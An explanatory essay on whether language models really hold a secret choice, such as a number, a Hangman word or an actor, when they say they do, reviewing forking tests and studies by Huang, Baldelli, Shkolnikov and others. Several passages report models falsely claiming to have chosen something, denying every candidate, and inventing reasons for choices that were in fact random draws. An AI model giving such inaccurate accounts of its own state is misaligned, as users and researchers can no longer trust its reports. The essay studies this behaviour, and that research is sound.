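An experimenter can detect the lazy agent by forking the game, which means continuing the same transcript several times independently and comparing the results. Suppose the experimenter makes four forks after "Ready" and asks about a different number in each. A player with a number in mind would say "yes" in exactly one fork. The lazy agent says "yes" with probability 1/4 in each fork, regardless of the others, so it says "yes" exactly once in 42% of such tests, never in 32%, and more than once in 26%.

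This limits what averages can show. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that if a model has a fixed number, its probabilities of saying "yes" to each number must add up to 1. A wrong total shows that the model has no fixed number. But the lazy agent's four probabilities of 25% also add up to 1, so a correct total doesn't show that a number is fixed. To show that, repeated forks would have to give 100% for one number and 0% for the rest.

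The theorem can be repaired by comparing forks with separate games. Let p(n) be the probability that an agent names the number n when the user asks for it straight after "Ready". Two forks use separate random draws, so they name the same number with probability

p(1)² + p(2)² + p(3)² + p(4)²

Two separate games with the same text up to that point also agree with exactly this probability. An agent that has only the transcript can't tell whether it is continuing an earlier game or playing a new one with the same text.

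| Agent | p(1), p(2), p(3), p(4) | Two forks agree | Two separate games agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Lazy with a favourite | 10%, 10%, 70%, 10% | 52% | 52% |
| Always picks 3 | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random and keeps a private note | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 100% | 25% |

Only the last agent has different figures in the two right-hand columns, because its forks share the note while separate games have separate notes. Without a private record, a choice can't both vary between games with identical text and agree across the forks of one game. If the forks always agree, one number must have a probability of 100%, so the weights and the text already determine it. The same is true of yes-or-no questions, where each answer would have to be certain.

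This holds only if the confirmation text is the same whichever number the model chooses. If the model can word its confirmation freely, the wording could encode the number, for example in the count of exclamation marks, and the transcript would then contain the choice. Telling the model to write only "Ready" prevents this.

Baldelli and colleagues' conclusion is closer to the repaired definition than their own definition is, because it refers to staying consistent with "a fixed hidden state". Their Hangman experiment also forks the conversation, so it tests whether the choice is fixed, not just whether the replies avoid contradictions.

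### Could the key-value cache hold the choice?

The key-value cache seems to offer a way around this result, because models use unwritten computations from earlier positions. A number could apparently be stored in the cache at "Ready", where the user can't see it.

But the text determines everything in the cache, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally proves. Chance affects which token the software picks next, but the transcript then includes that token. The cache can therefore hold a plan that follows from the text, but not a random choice that the text doesn't record.

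Jahrens and Martinetz express the same point in terms of information. If X is the text so far, S the model's internal state and Y its output, then

I(S; Y | X) = 0

Someone who already knows what the model will do with a given text can't predict its output any better by also looking at the internal state. The state still affects the output. For example, the representation of "rabbit" at the line break changed what Claude wrote, even though the first line of the couplet determined that representation.

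The paper defines a thought as hidden information that affects the output and isn't fully determined by the input. Under this definition, the planned "rabbit" isn't a thought, because the text determines it, and the claim in the title follows almost immediately. The paper adds that a model couldn't settle on one option even if text-determined thoughts counted. The equation doesn't support this, because a model can give one option a probability of 100% from the text alone, as the agent that always picks 3 does. The paper's argument about training explains why a model would tend to spread its probabilities, but it doesn't show that settling on one option is impossible.

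A network with a stronger internal memory wouldn't necessarily be better at keeping an unwritten choice. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a design that passes an internal state from each token to the next, alongside the cache, but software can still rebuild that state by replaying the text alone. To keep a random choice, a model must carry a state forward, and some chance event must also change that state without being recorded in the text.

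There are exceptions, but they all involve something that the current text doesn't determine:

- The software may delete text but keep the cache. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) gives the example of three tokens, A, B and C. If the software drops A after the model has processed C, the entries for B and C still reflect A. A number that the model wrote and the software then dropped could leave traces in this way.
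- An experimenter may change the hidden states directly, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did when they added a concept to Qwen's first exchange.
- Rounding errors can differ between runs of the same text. A network could in principle magnify them into different numbers, but training gives it no obvious reason to do so.

### Why a planned rhyme comes back

Claude could plan "rabbit" at the line break and write it several words later, without writing the plan down, because the text already there produces the plan. Running the couplet's first line through the model again gives the same representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering Qwen3 in their rhyme tests, the original rhyme usually returned, because the first line was still there.

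The instruction to think of a number also produces the same hidden states every time, so if those states favour 7, they favour 7 in every game with that text. A free choice would require them to favour different numbers in different games. A poem that mentions a carrot and needs a rhyme for "grab it" leaves few good options, whereas a request for any number from 1 to 10 leaves ten. How much the text narrows the options matters more than whether the model is choosing a word or a number. A model that favoured one number strongly enough would appear to remember it as reliably as a rhyme.

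The words written after the plan also affect whether a re-run makes the same choice. A re-run from the line break reproduces both candidates but doesn't settle which will end the line. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" fits far better than the other candidate. Because of backward planning, the line reflects much of the choice before the rhyme appears, so a re-run from that point is likely to end the same way. "Ready" fits every number equally well, so it gives no information about which number was chosen.

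### Has ChatGPT chosen a number once it says "Ready"?

A dispute about these questions on the forum LessWrong began with Bill Benzon's blog post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (19 February 2023). Benzon objected to a remark by the scientist Stephen Wolfram that ChatGPT has no global plan for what it writes. ChatGPT's stories usually went through the same five stages: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. To Benzon, this looked like a loose global plan in place from the first words.

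One commenter on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* replied that the model has to build any plan from the text "Once upon a", and then build it again from scratch at "Once upon a time,". Another compared the text to a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor even though the connection has no memory. On this view, it is hard to distinguish rebuilding a plan from the text from keeping it.

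The comparison fits stories well. Each sentence makes some continuations more likely, and the next forward pass can continue from the text so far. But a reader pointed out that the model would probably finish a half-written story the same way even if a person had written the first half, in which case the plan for that half would not have been the model's. A story's familiar shape is therefore weak evidence that the model planned that particular story from the start.

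One commenter then gave Benzon a harder case, in which a user asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, say only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions truthfully. The commenter thought ChatGPT would not have chosen a number when it said "Ready", and expected that different questions could lead to different numbers. Another commenter doubted that ChatGPT would even give consistent answers. They thought a more capable model might, but that the questions would still influence which number came out.

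The commenter asked why, in that case, anyone would say that ChatGPT has a plan for a story. The reply was that a story continues without new input, whereas each question in the number game changes the text. That difference is real but not decisive, because random sampling can still lead to different numbers when the model plays both sides of the game and nobody adds input.

Another participant called the question unscientific, arguing that if the answers are always correct, no evidence could show whether the model had chosen a number by the time it said "Ready". This is true of any number of games that each run once from start to finish, because the lazy agent plays them exactly as an honest player would. Forks could provide that evidence, however, and the first commenter had already noted that a proper test would have to run the model several times with the same seed or copy its complete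 state after "Ready".

By the end of the discussion, one commenter observed that everyone seemed to agree on the computations and disagreed mainly about the word "plan". In the number game, most of that disagreement disappears if "chosen" means that every fork of the conversation would reveal the same number. By that standard, a model that has just said "Ready" has chosen a number only if its weights and the text so far already determine it.

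### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

During the dispute, one commenter said that the model hadn't chosen a number after "Ready", "though it does at temperature zero". At that setting, if the model also asks the questions, only one continuation is possible, so the number it will give is already settled, along with every other word.

With a real user, the number still depends on the questions, even if the agent's answers are completely predictable. Suppose the lazy agent always gives its more probable answer. Right after "Ready", its chance of saying "yes" to "Is it 1?" is 25%, so it says "no". It also says "no" to 2, 3 and 4 in separate forks, so across the forks it denies every number. Within a single game it stays consistent. If the user asks about 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, it ends up with 3 or 4, depending on how it breaks a tie. If the user asks in reverse order, it ends up with 2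 or 1.

Asking the same question repeatedly at temperature zero therefore reveals very little, because the answer has to be the same each time, apart from rounding effects. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) calls such re-runs "tautological on deterministic trajectories" and instead tracks the probability the model gives each answer on a fixed list as the text grows. The model has committed at the first point where its eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses the lead afterwards. If all ten numbers are about equally likely after "Ready", the model hasn't committed to any of them, even if it would always produce the same one at temperature zero.

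*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines the two settings. The software uses temperature zero until the user asks for the secret number and samples at random only for the final answer, so every game is identical up to that answer. If the model gives different numbers in different games, the difference must come from the random sampling, so no game had its own number beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. A single predictable answer doesn't show an earlier choice either, because the question has changed the text and therefore the model's hidden states.

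A fixed random seed can't serve as the network's private record, even though it can differ between games, persists from one reply to the next, and doesn't appear in the transcript. The network never receives the seed, which affects only how the software picks a token once the probabilities are ready. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* notes that the software needs the state of its random number generator, as well as the text, to reproduce the same sampled output.

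Reusing the same seed doesn't help, as the four forks of the lazy agent show. Suppose the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if u is less than the probability of "yes". With the same seed, u is the same in all four forks. If u is 0.1, the agent says "yes" to 1, 2, 3 and 4. If u is 0.6, it says "no" to all four. No seed makes it say "yes" exactly once, so it does worse than with independent draws.

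Jahrens and Martinetz make a similar objection. Even with a fixed seed, changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may change the answer. They also describe a game of 20 questions in which ChatGPT confirmed that it was thinking of an actor. They continued the conversation from that point three separate times, and each time the user gave up and asked who it was. ChatGPT named Keanu Reeves in two of the continuations. In the third, it suggested playing a little longer, and when the user asked whether the actor was Keanu Reeves, it said no.

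## What do models do when asked to keep a number or an object secret?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a person playing it with ChatGPT, which has agreed to think of the object. The person gives up, and ChatGPT names an object that fits all its answers. The person then regenerates that reply. Sometimes ChatGPT will name a different object that also fits all its answers.

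Pressing the regenerate button produces a new reveal from the same conversation. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name it every time, so a different object is evidence that the model had not already chosen one. Getting the same object twice is much weaker evidence that it had. ChatGPT named Keanu Reeves in two of the three continuations of the actor game described earlier, so a user who regenerated only once could easily have missed the difference. Late in a game, the answers may also leave only one good candidate, which the model could name repeatedly without having chosen it earlier.

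### An improviser, not an actor

Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chat model as playing a character. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant, the model continues as such an assistant would. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the model hasn't settled on one character beforehand. They call each character it might be playing a simulacrum, and they describe the model as holding many simulacra "in superposition", meaning a probability distribution over the characters that fit the text so far. Likewise, the model hasn't settled on a secret object, and each answer it gives rules out the objects that don't fit.

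A purely mechanical description of the model covers only the probabilities for the next token. The role-play account adds that the possible answers depend on each other. If the model happens to say that its object is alive, its later answers should fit a cat or an oak tree, but no longer a kettle. The account also explains that the model says it has thought of an object because the character it is playing would have done so.

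The account doesn't propose a new mechanism, and Shanahan and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the candidates anywhere. They had base models in mind and say it is unclear how well the account fits models with further training, which every model in the experiments below has had. They also assume that the answers will be consistent, like those of the lazy agent in the previous section, but real models often give inconsistent answers.

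### Denying every number

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models on the number game, with a range of 1 to 10. They added up the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers. The total should be 1 if a model has a fixed number and answers honestly.

In the January 2026 version of the paper, 11 of the 17 models have totals within 0.05 of zero, so they denied practically every number. (One of these totals is printed as −0.005, which must be an error, since a rate can't be negative.) Three models have totals close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085 and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 0. The other three models fall in between, with DeepSeek-R1 the highest at 0.64.

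When the models did say "yes", they usually said it to 7, which is also a favourite with people. The August version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%.

A model with no number in mind might well say "no" to all ten numbers, because "no" is the right answer nine times out of ten whichever number the user asks about. A model that followed those odds exactly would say "yes" in 10% of runs, but one that leans too heavily towards the likelier answer would never say it. Some models may also have said "no" because the user had asked them to keep the number secret. The test relies on honest answers, so a total of zero could mean either that a model has no number or that it is denying the one it has.

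### A total of 1 without a number

The August version of GPT-4o seems to come close to passing, but its total depended heavily on the range:

| Range | Total of the "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.60 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.03 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.09 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.01 |

When the model had three numbers to choose from, it accepted each one in 73% of runs on average, but when it had only two, it denied both. The total of 1.085 for ten numbers is therefore probably close to 1 by coincidence.

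Even a total of exactly 1 for every range wouldn't show that a model had a number, because the lazy agent gets that total too. With ten numbers, the lazy agent says "yes" to each with probability 0.1, so across ten forks it says "yes" exactly once only 39% of the time (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). With GPT-4o's actual rates, the figure would be 49%.

The individual rates are more useful than their total. When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1, which makes the software favour likely tokens more strongly, GPT-4o accepted 7 in 89.5% of runs and almost nothing else except 6. The test found a general preference for 7, because the number would be 7 in nearly every game, even though the result looks much more like a player with a number in mind.

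The researchers also supplied the line in which the model says it has thought of an integer, instead of letting the model write it. This kept any hidden number out of the wording, but it also meant that reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had no chance to pick a number in their hidden reasoning before the user asked about a particular one. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't help in this game, but they didn't test reasoning models that played it from the start.

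### Rock, paper, scissors

Jahrens and Martinetz propose a more direct test using their game of rock, paper, scissors. After the model has confirmed its choice and the user asks what it was, the experimenter looks at the probabilities of the three options before the software draws a token. If the model has made a choice, the probability should be concentrated on one option, so if all three remain likely, it hasn't made one.

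The lazy agent passes the sum test but fails this one, because it gives each option a probability of one third. A model that always favours rock would pass. A standard model with no private record can pass only by always favouring one option in this way. Jahrens and Martinetz present the game as a thought experiment and report no measurements.

Shkolnikov made a similar measurement on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten two-digit numbers, indexed from 0 to 9, and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software again supplied the "DONE". When the model then had to say which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten.

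In another version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was index 8. Both models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When asked for the number instead of its index, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also had the software pick a choice at random and added it to the text. The models stayed consistent with that choice in about 99% of continuations.

The games had identical text, so none of them could have had a choice of its own. The measurement shows that the models also had no dominant favourite among these ten options. In the comparison, the models reported a secret when the text contained one. That removes a doubt about the number game, where a model might have had a number and denied it.

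### Can a secret drift if nobody chose it?

A favourite can also change as the questions accumulate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked this in longer games in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. A model had to secretly choose one item from a list of ten numbers or ten objects, while a second model asked yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked for the secret item's position in the list. The main game continued without that question, so one probe couldn't influence the next.

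GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all changed their answer at least once in every game. Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, did so in 95% of the number games and all of the object games. In the number game, the share of turns with a change ranged from 17% for Seed-1.6 to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran these models at temperature zero, so the changes came from the new questions and answers, not from random sampling.

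Luo and colleagues interpret this as the model's belief drifting away from its original target. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no original target. The answer to the side-branch question shows which option the model favours after reading that question, and it can change even if no earlier belief has changed. In Shkolnikov's own games, repeated probes produced similar changes when nobody had stated a choice, but the changes almost disappeared when the text stated one.

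Changing the secret is sometimes the correct move. In Shkolnikov's games, the software also wrote the answers to the questions, and two of those answers together ruled out every option except index 8. A model that had named index 3 at the start had to switch to index 8 to stay consistent with them. A lazy agent would also name index 8, since it names whatever still fits.

GPT-4o behaved much like this in Luo and colleagues' games. Another model checked GPT-4o's answers and found no contradictions in either game, although the secret GPT-4o named changed every time. With only ten candidates, all listed in the prompt, a model can fairly easily give consistent answers without having chosen a secret.

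The researchers also tried to train the drift away in Qwen2.5-14B by rewarding it for keeping its probabilities close to those at the first probe. The share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, but the checker found contradictions in all the games both before and after the training. A model can evidently learn to keep naming the same number without learning to give answers that are consistent with it.

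### Contradictions over a long game

Huang and colleagues made consistency much harder in their yes-or-no game. The model had to think of an object and then answer up to 250 randomly chosen questions. Each question compared the object's volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of one of 60 reference objects. The game ended early if no object could fit all the answers, for example because the model had said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

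GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in all 200. Unlike the number game, this one doesn't require forking the conversation, because the contradictions occur within a single conversation. A perfect lazy agent would never have contradicted itself, so the role-play account overstates these models' consistency when it claims that each answer fits the earlier ones.

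Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stored object. A person with an object in mind can answer each question by thinking about that object, however many questions came before. A model without one has to check every new answer against a growing list of old ones. To test this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-4o some help:

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games with a contradiction, out of 200 | Average number of questions before it |
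|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 75 |
| The correct rankings of the reference objects | 194 | 55 |
| The secret object, named at every step | 158 | 68 |
| Both | 145 | 88 |

These results count against the explanation. If GPT-4o failed mainly because it had no stored object, naming the object at every step should have prevented most of the contradictions. The number fell only from 173 to 158, and to 145 with the rankings added, so GPT-4o usually contradicted itself even when it had all the information it needed.

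The model's comparisons may have been unreliable. When it knew the object, 57% of the contradictions concerned density or hardness, compared with 31% without help. Whether a guitar is denser than ice is hard to say, and a model could easily judge such cases differently from one question to the next. The scoring may also have been too strict, because the paper counts answers as contradictory if no object on the researchers' list fits them, even if some other object would. For example, a model thinking of a lorry could be marked as contradicting itself for saying that its object is heavier than an elephant but lighter than a train.

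The game is therefore a better test of how well GPT-4o keeps a long series of comparisons consistent than of whether it holds an object. Both models date from 2024. A stronger model might get through all 250 questions, but that wouldn't show that it had chosen an object.

### A mind-reading trick

Huang and colleagues' third experiment uses a magician's routine. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and then to rearrange them in its head. With 2, 7, 4 and 9, for example, the routine could begin like this:

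1. Repeat the four numbers: 2 7 4 9 2 7 4 9.
2. Move the first number to the end: 7 4 9 2 7 4 9 2.
3. Move the first three numbers into the middle: 2 7 7 4 9 4 9 2.
4. Set the first number aside. It is a 2, and there is another 2 at the end of the row.

The remaining steps shuffle and discard numbers until only that last 2 is left. The user then asks for the remaining number and the one set aside. These two numbers match no matter which four the player started with, so the researchers can check the answer without knowing the starting numbers.

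Without written reasoning, the models gave matching numbers in 0% to 26% of 150 trials. Most models were below 6%, and Llama 3.1 405B did best. Reasoning models generally did far better. DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini did so in only 54.

DeepSeek-R1 could get a perfect score without having held any numbers during the routine. All the instructions are in the transcript when it has to answer, so it can invent four numbers then and work through the steps in writing. Huang and colleagues accept this and call written reasoning a way around the problem.

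It is less clear why the other models failed. They may not have held four numbers, or they may have held them but been unable to carry out the long series of dependent steps in their layers without writing anything down. Earlier experiments showed that models have a limited ability to do this. Researchers could separate the two problems by putting the four numbers in the prompt and still forbidding written reasoning. The score is also loose, because a model that answers "7" to both questions passes regardless of what it did beforehand.

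GPT-4.1 often refused to answer and replied that nobody had given it any numbers. Huang and colleagues had again written the model's side of the conversation, including the line claiming to have four numbers, and no numbers appeared anywhere. They treat the refusal as a mistake, though GPT-4.1's reply was arguably the most accurate statement any of the models made.

### What a false report shows about a model's other reports

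Huang and colleagues warn that models make "false promises" when they claim to have thought of a number. Their number game is poor evidence for this because the researchers, not the model, wrote that a number had been chosen. The actor game that Jahrens and Martinetz describe is better evidence, because ChatGPT itself wrote that it had thought of an actor, and the actor's identity varied between its continuations. People who write that sentence usually have someone in mind, but a model trained on their text can learn to write it without having anyone in mind. The sentence alone is therefore no evidence that the model has chosen an actor.

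Some people in online debates about AI consciousness argue that if a model reports a number it doesn't have, it probably makes up its reports of feelings too, so those reports give us no reason to think it is conscious. The argument does weaken the evidence from fluent descriptions of inner states, which aren't enough on their own because the model would produce the same words without the state.

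Failing the number game doesn't show that models have no access to their own states. A model could fail because it never picks a number, because it picks one that later layers can't use, or because it misreports the one it picked. For a standard model, the first explanation is enough, because the rules forbid it to use a token for the number. This limits how the model can make a random choice, and it would apply even to a model that could report its hidden states perfectly.

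After a model says it has chosen a number, it can still read the hidden states from that moment, or the software can rebuild them. If those states had singled out a number, the model could in principle have used it. People sometimes compare the model to someone who loses their memory overnight and reads in a transcript that they chose a number yesterday, but this is misleading because that person did have a number and lost it.

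A model's report that it has thought of one number is false if it has only a spread of probabilities over several, though it may be fair to say, as some defenders of the models do, that it has something in mind. Defenders also point out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and nobody concludes that they aren't conscious. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about consciousness from one false report, but it is a weaker defence of the report itself, since people who say they have thought of a number normally have.

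Passing the test would prove just as little about consciousness. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model could write "42" in a hidden note and answer every question from it. Few people would consider a model conscious because it used such a note.

Researchers have to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too to find out whether the report reflects that state. Anthropic did this in its experiment with the word "bread", and the results suggest that some of Claude's reports depend at least partly on internal states. But Claude also made up reasons for the word. Shkolnikov found something similar in the game with ten options, where the models explained why they had chosen an option that had actually been decided by a random draw. When the instructions had supplied a reason, such as that the index was even, the models repeated it.

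Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a model's false statement many times to find out why the model made it. If the answers vary widely, the model is making them up. If they hardly vary, the model may have wrong information stored in its weights, like a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final that keeps naming France as the champions. A model playing a deceptive character may also give stable answers, but these should change with what the listener already knows.

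If the secret number varies when the answer is regenerated, the model had not fixed it in advance. Getting the same number every time doesn't confirm that it had, because a model that always answers 7 may just be very likely to produce 7 when asked, whatever its hidden states contained when it wrote that it had chosen.

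## What lets a hidden choice last from one reply to the next?

A model can keep a secret word throughout a game if the software stores the word where the user can't see it and shows it to the model again before each reply. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with four open models that write out their reasoning before they reply: OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 and 235 billion).

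### Four turns, then a fork

The model had to pick a word and show it as a row of blanks. A simple program then guessed letters, favouring common ones. After four turns, the researchers split the game into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, for a yes-or-no answer only. The candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the blanks and letters so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four.

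The researchers sorted the failures into four kinds:

- Leakage: the secret appeared in the conversation before anyone asked for it.
- Over-confirmation: the model said yes to the revealed word and to at least one other.
- State substitution: it said no to the revealed word and yes to another.
- All denial: it said no to all five.

In the second task, the Diagnosis Simulator, the model played a patient with an illness of its own choosing and answered yes-or-no questions about symptoms. Medical students might practise this way, but they would learn little if the illness changed between answers.

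Each model played 50 games of each task with each kind of storage. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates.

| What the model received besides the conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Retrieved pieces of the conversation (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note, rewritten in full every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
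| A private note, edited in places every turn | 30–100% | 16–92% |
| A private note that the model updated when it saw fit | 6–92% | 10–68% |

For the first row, the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after every reply, and the models passed between one and six of their 50 Hangman games. The lazy agent, which decides as it goes, would do about as well. If only the five candidates were still possible, it would say yes to the revealed word with probability 0.2 and no to each of the other four with probability 0.8, so it would pass about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.08).

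The models failed in different ways. The smaller gpt-oss model usually denied every candidate. The larger one did the same with illnesses, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Forking the game after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

### Why retrieval fails

The four retrieval systems, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, save pieces of a conversation outside the model and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. With these systems, the model did no better at Hangman than with the conversation alone, because the secret word was never in the conversation. If the model chose a word, it did so in its reasoning, which the software deleted without passing it to the memory system.

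Baldelli and colleagues show what the memory systems supplied just before a fork. In one Hangman game, Mem0 supplied the letters the user had guessed and the fact that the user had six lives. A-Mem returned the user's instruction to choose a word privately. In a diagnosis game, Mem0's only entry was about not smoking. A better search would not have helped, because the stored memories did not contain the secret.

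### Keeping the reasoning or a short note

When the researchers kept all the earlier reasoning in the prompt, hidden from the user, the models passed at least 82% of their Hangman games. But this method took up about ten times as much space as the others, and the reasoning grew with every turn.

A private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens. It had sections for goals, facts and current observations. In one game, the facts section contained only the secret word, "puzzle", while another section listed the letters guessed and the lives left.

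The most reliable method used a second model call to rewrite the note. This call received the old note, the conversation, the new reply and the reasoning behind it, so it could save the secret before the software deleted the reasoning. Letting the model decide when to update its own note worked less well. Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games that way, compared with 92% when the second call rewrote its note. The largest Qwen3 model passed every Hangman game with a second call, whether the call rewrote the note or edited it.

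The larger gpt-oss model did better with a note than with its full reasoning in both tasks, although the researchers had expected the full reasoning to set an upper limit. In Hangman, it passed 98% of games with a rewritten note and 82% with its full reasoning. Some of that gap may be chance, because it passed at least 94% with its full reasoning when the researchers repeated the test with different fork points.

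None of this contradicts the theorem, because the model has written its choice down in text that it reads but the user can't see, either the kept reasoning or the note.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 suggested another solution after writing that it had no stored word. It offered to print a hash of the word, a code that anyone can compute from the word but can't easily reverse. The user could then check at the end that the word hadn't changed. But to recover the word from the hash, the model would have to hash dictionary words one by one until it found a match, and the user could do the same.

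### Weaker results with illnesses

Storage helped less in the Diagnosis Simulator. Qwen3 32B never passed more than 20% of games, whatever storage it received, and it often revealed the illness. The model has to keep the illness secret as well as remember it, and a note only helps it remember. Baldelli and colleagues attribute these leaks to training that rewards openness and helpfulness, but they didn't test that explanation.

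The two largest models gave opposite results. The larger gpt-oss model passed 96% of games with a rewritten note and 54% with its full reasoning, while the largest Qwen3 model passed 56% with the note and 82% with the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a note is generally better or worse than keeping the full reasoning.

Mem0's 50% with the larger gpt-oss model is probably due to the model's tendency to choose one illness, sarcoidosis, rather than to successful retrieval. A model that names sarcoidosis in nearly every game and answers yes when asked about it can pass without any memory of an earlier choice. The smaller gpt-oss model also tended to choose one illness, a liver disease called primary biliary cholangitis, but this didn't help it because it usually answered no to every candidate.

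The models had favourite words in Hangman too, such as "planet" for the larger gpt-oss model and "python" for the smaller. A favourite word could also inflate scores when a model could keep a note, but it probably explains little of the 98% pass rate in Hangman, because the same model passed only 12% of games without any storage.

### When developers keep the reasoning

Baldelli and colleagues assume that chat software deletes a model's reasoning after each reply, which was the rule for both model families they tested, gpt-oss and Qwen3. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. Qwen3's rule is in its chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template removes all reasoning from before the user's latest message, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things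 Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*.

Many newer models keep their reasoning from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, used to describe reasoning as discarded between steps, but the current version limits this default to models released before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 models can read their reasoning from earlier replies unless the developer turns this off, and GPT-6.1 Sol also supports this. The developer's software has to send the earlier reasoning back with each request or refer to a copy that OpenAI has stored. Developers can't read the reasoning, but they can request a summary, which could reveal a hidden choice.

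Claude Opus 4.5 was the first Anthropic model to keep all its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, later Opus models, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models do the same. Older models, including the Sonnet 4.5 that Baldelli and colleagues tested, keep only the reasoning for the reply in progress.

These rules apply to the interfaces developers use to build software. An app can still leave out the earlier reasoning, which Anthropic allows in ordinary conversation. The model also has to write the choice down. Recent Claude models decide whether a request needs reasoning, and they may skip it for a request as simple as thinking of a number and saying "Ready", which would leave no written choice to keep.

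Open models have moved in the same direction. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, checked its software against the official templates and lists how each version treats earlier reasoning:

| Family | Drops it | Lets the developer choose | Keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 27B, by default |
| Kimi | K2.5 | K2.6 | K2.7 Code, always |
| GLM | 5.1 and 5.2, by default | All three versions | 5.3, by default |

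Not every recent model follows this trend. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* tells developers to remove the previous turn's reasoning in ordinary conversations.

### Tool calls and lost reasoning

Tool calls usually have a different rule. In a tool call, the model sends the software a request, such as a weather lookup, and waits for the result. Since the reply isn't finished, the model may need the reasoning that led to the call. Even gpt-oss, Qwen3 and the older Claude models therefore keep their reasoning while they wait, but lose it once the reply is complete and the user writes again. But OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface discards reasoning after every request, according to its documentation as quoted in the forum thread *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*, and each tool result requires a new request.

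DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that the interface to DeepSeek V4 ignores earlier reasoning in a conversation without tools. Once the model has made a tool call, developers must send its reasoning back in all later turns. In a plain game of Hangman, DeepSeek V4 would therefore lose a word it had chosen only in its reasoning. If it had also called a tool in that reply, even for something unrelated like the weather, it would still have the word on the next turn.

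Even if a model normally keeps its reasoning between replies, switching models can make that reasoning unavailable. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose Fable chooses a Hangman word and the software then switches to Opus for one reply. Opus has to answer the next guess without knowing the word. When the software switches back, Fable can read its old reasoning again, but Opus's answer may not fit the word.

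Editing an earlier message can have a similar effect. On newer Claude models, any reasoning after the edit fails a check, and the request either returns an error or goes ahead without that reasoning. OpenAI has a similar rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. OpenAI also removes reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model, partly to stop others from training models on the reasoning.

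### Passing vectors instead of text

Some designs replace written reasoning with vectors that the model passes to itself. The best known, Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024), feeds the top hidden state back into the bottom of the network as a vector called a continuous thought. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this vector keeps information the model would lose by writing a token, such as other plausible next steps.

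Write h(…) for the top hidden state after the model has processed whatever is in the brackets. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general form of the procedure, in which g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment:

- first thought: z₁ = g(h(prompt))
- second thought: z₂ = g(h(prompt, z₁))
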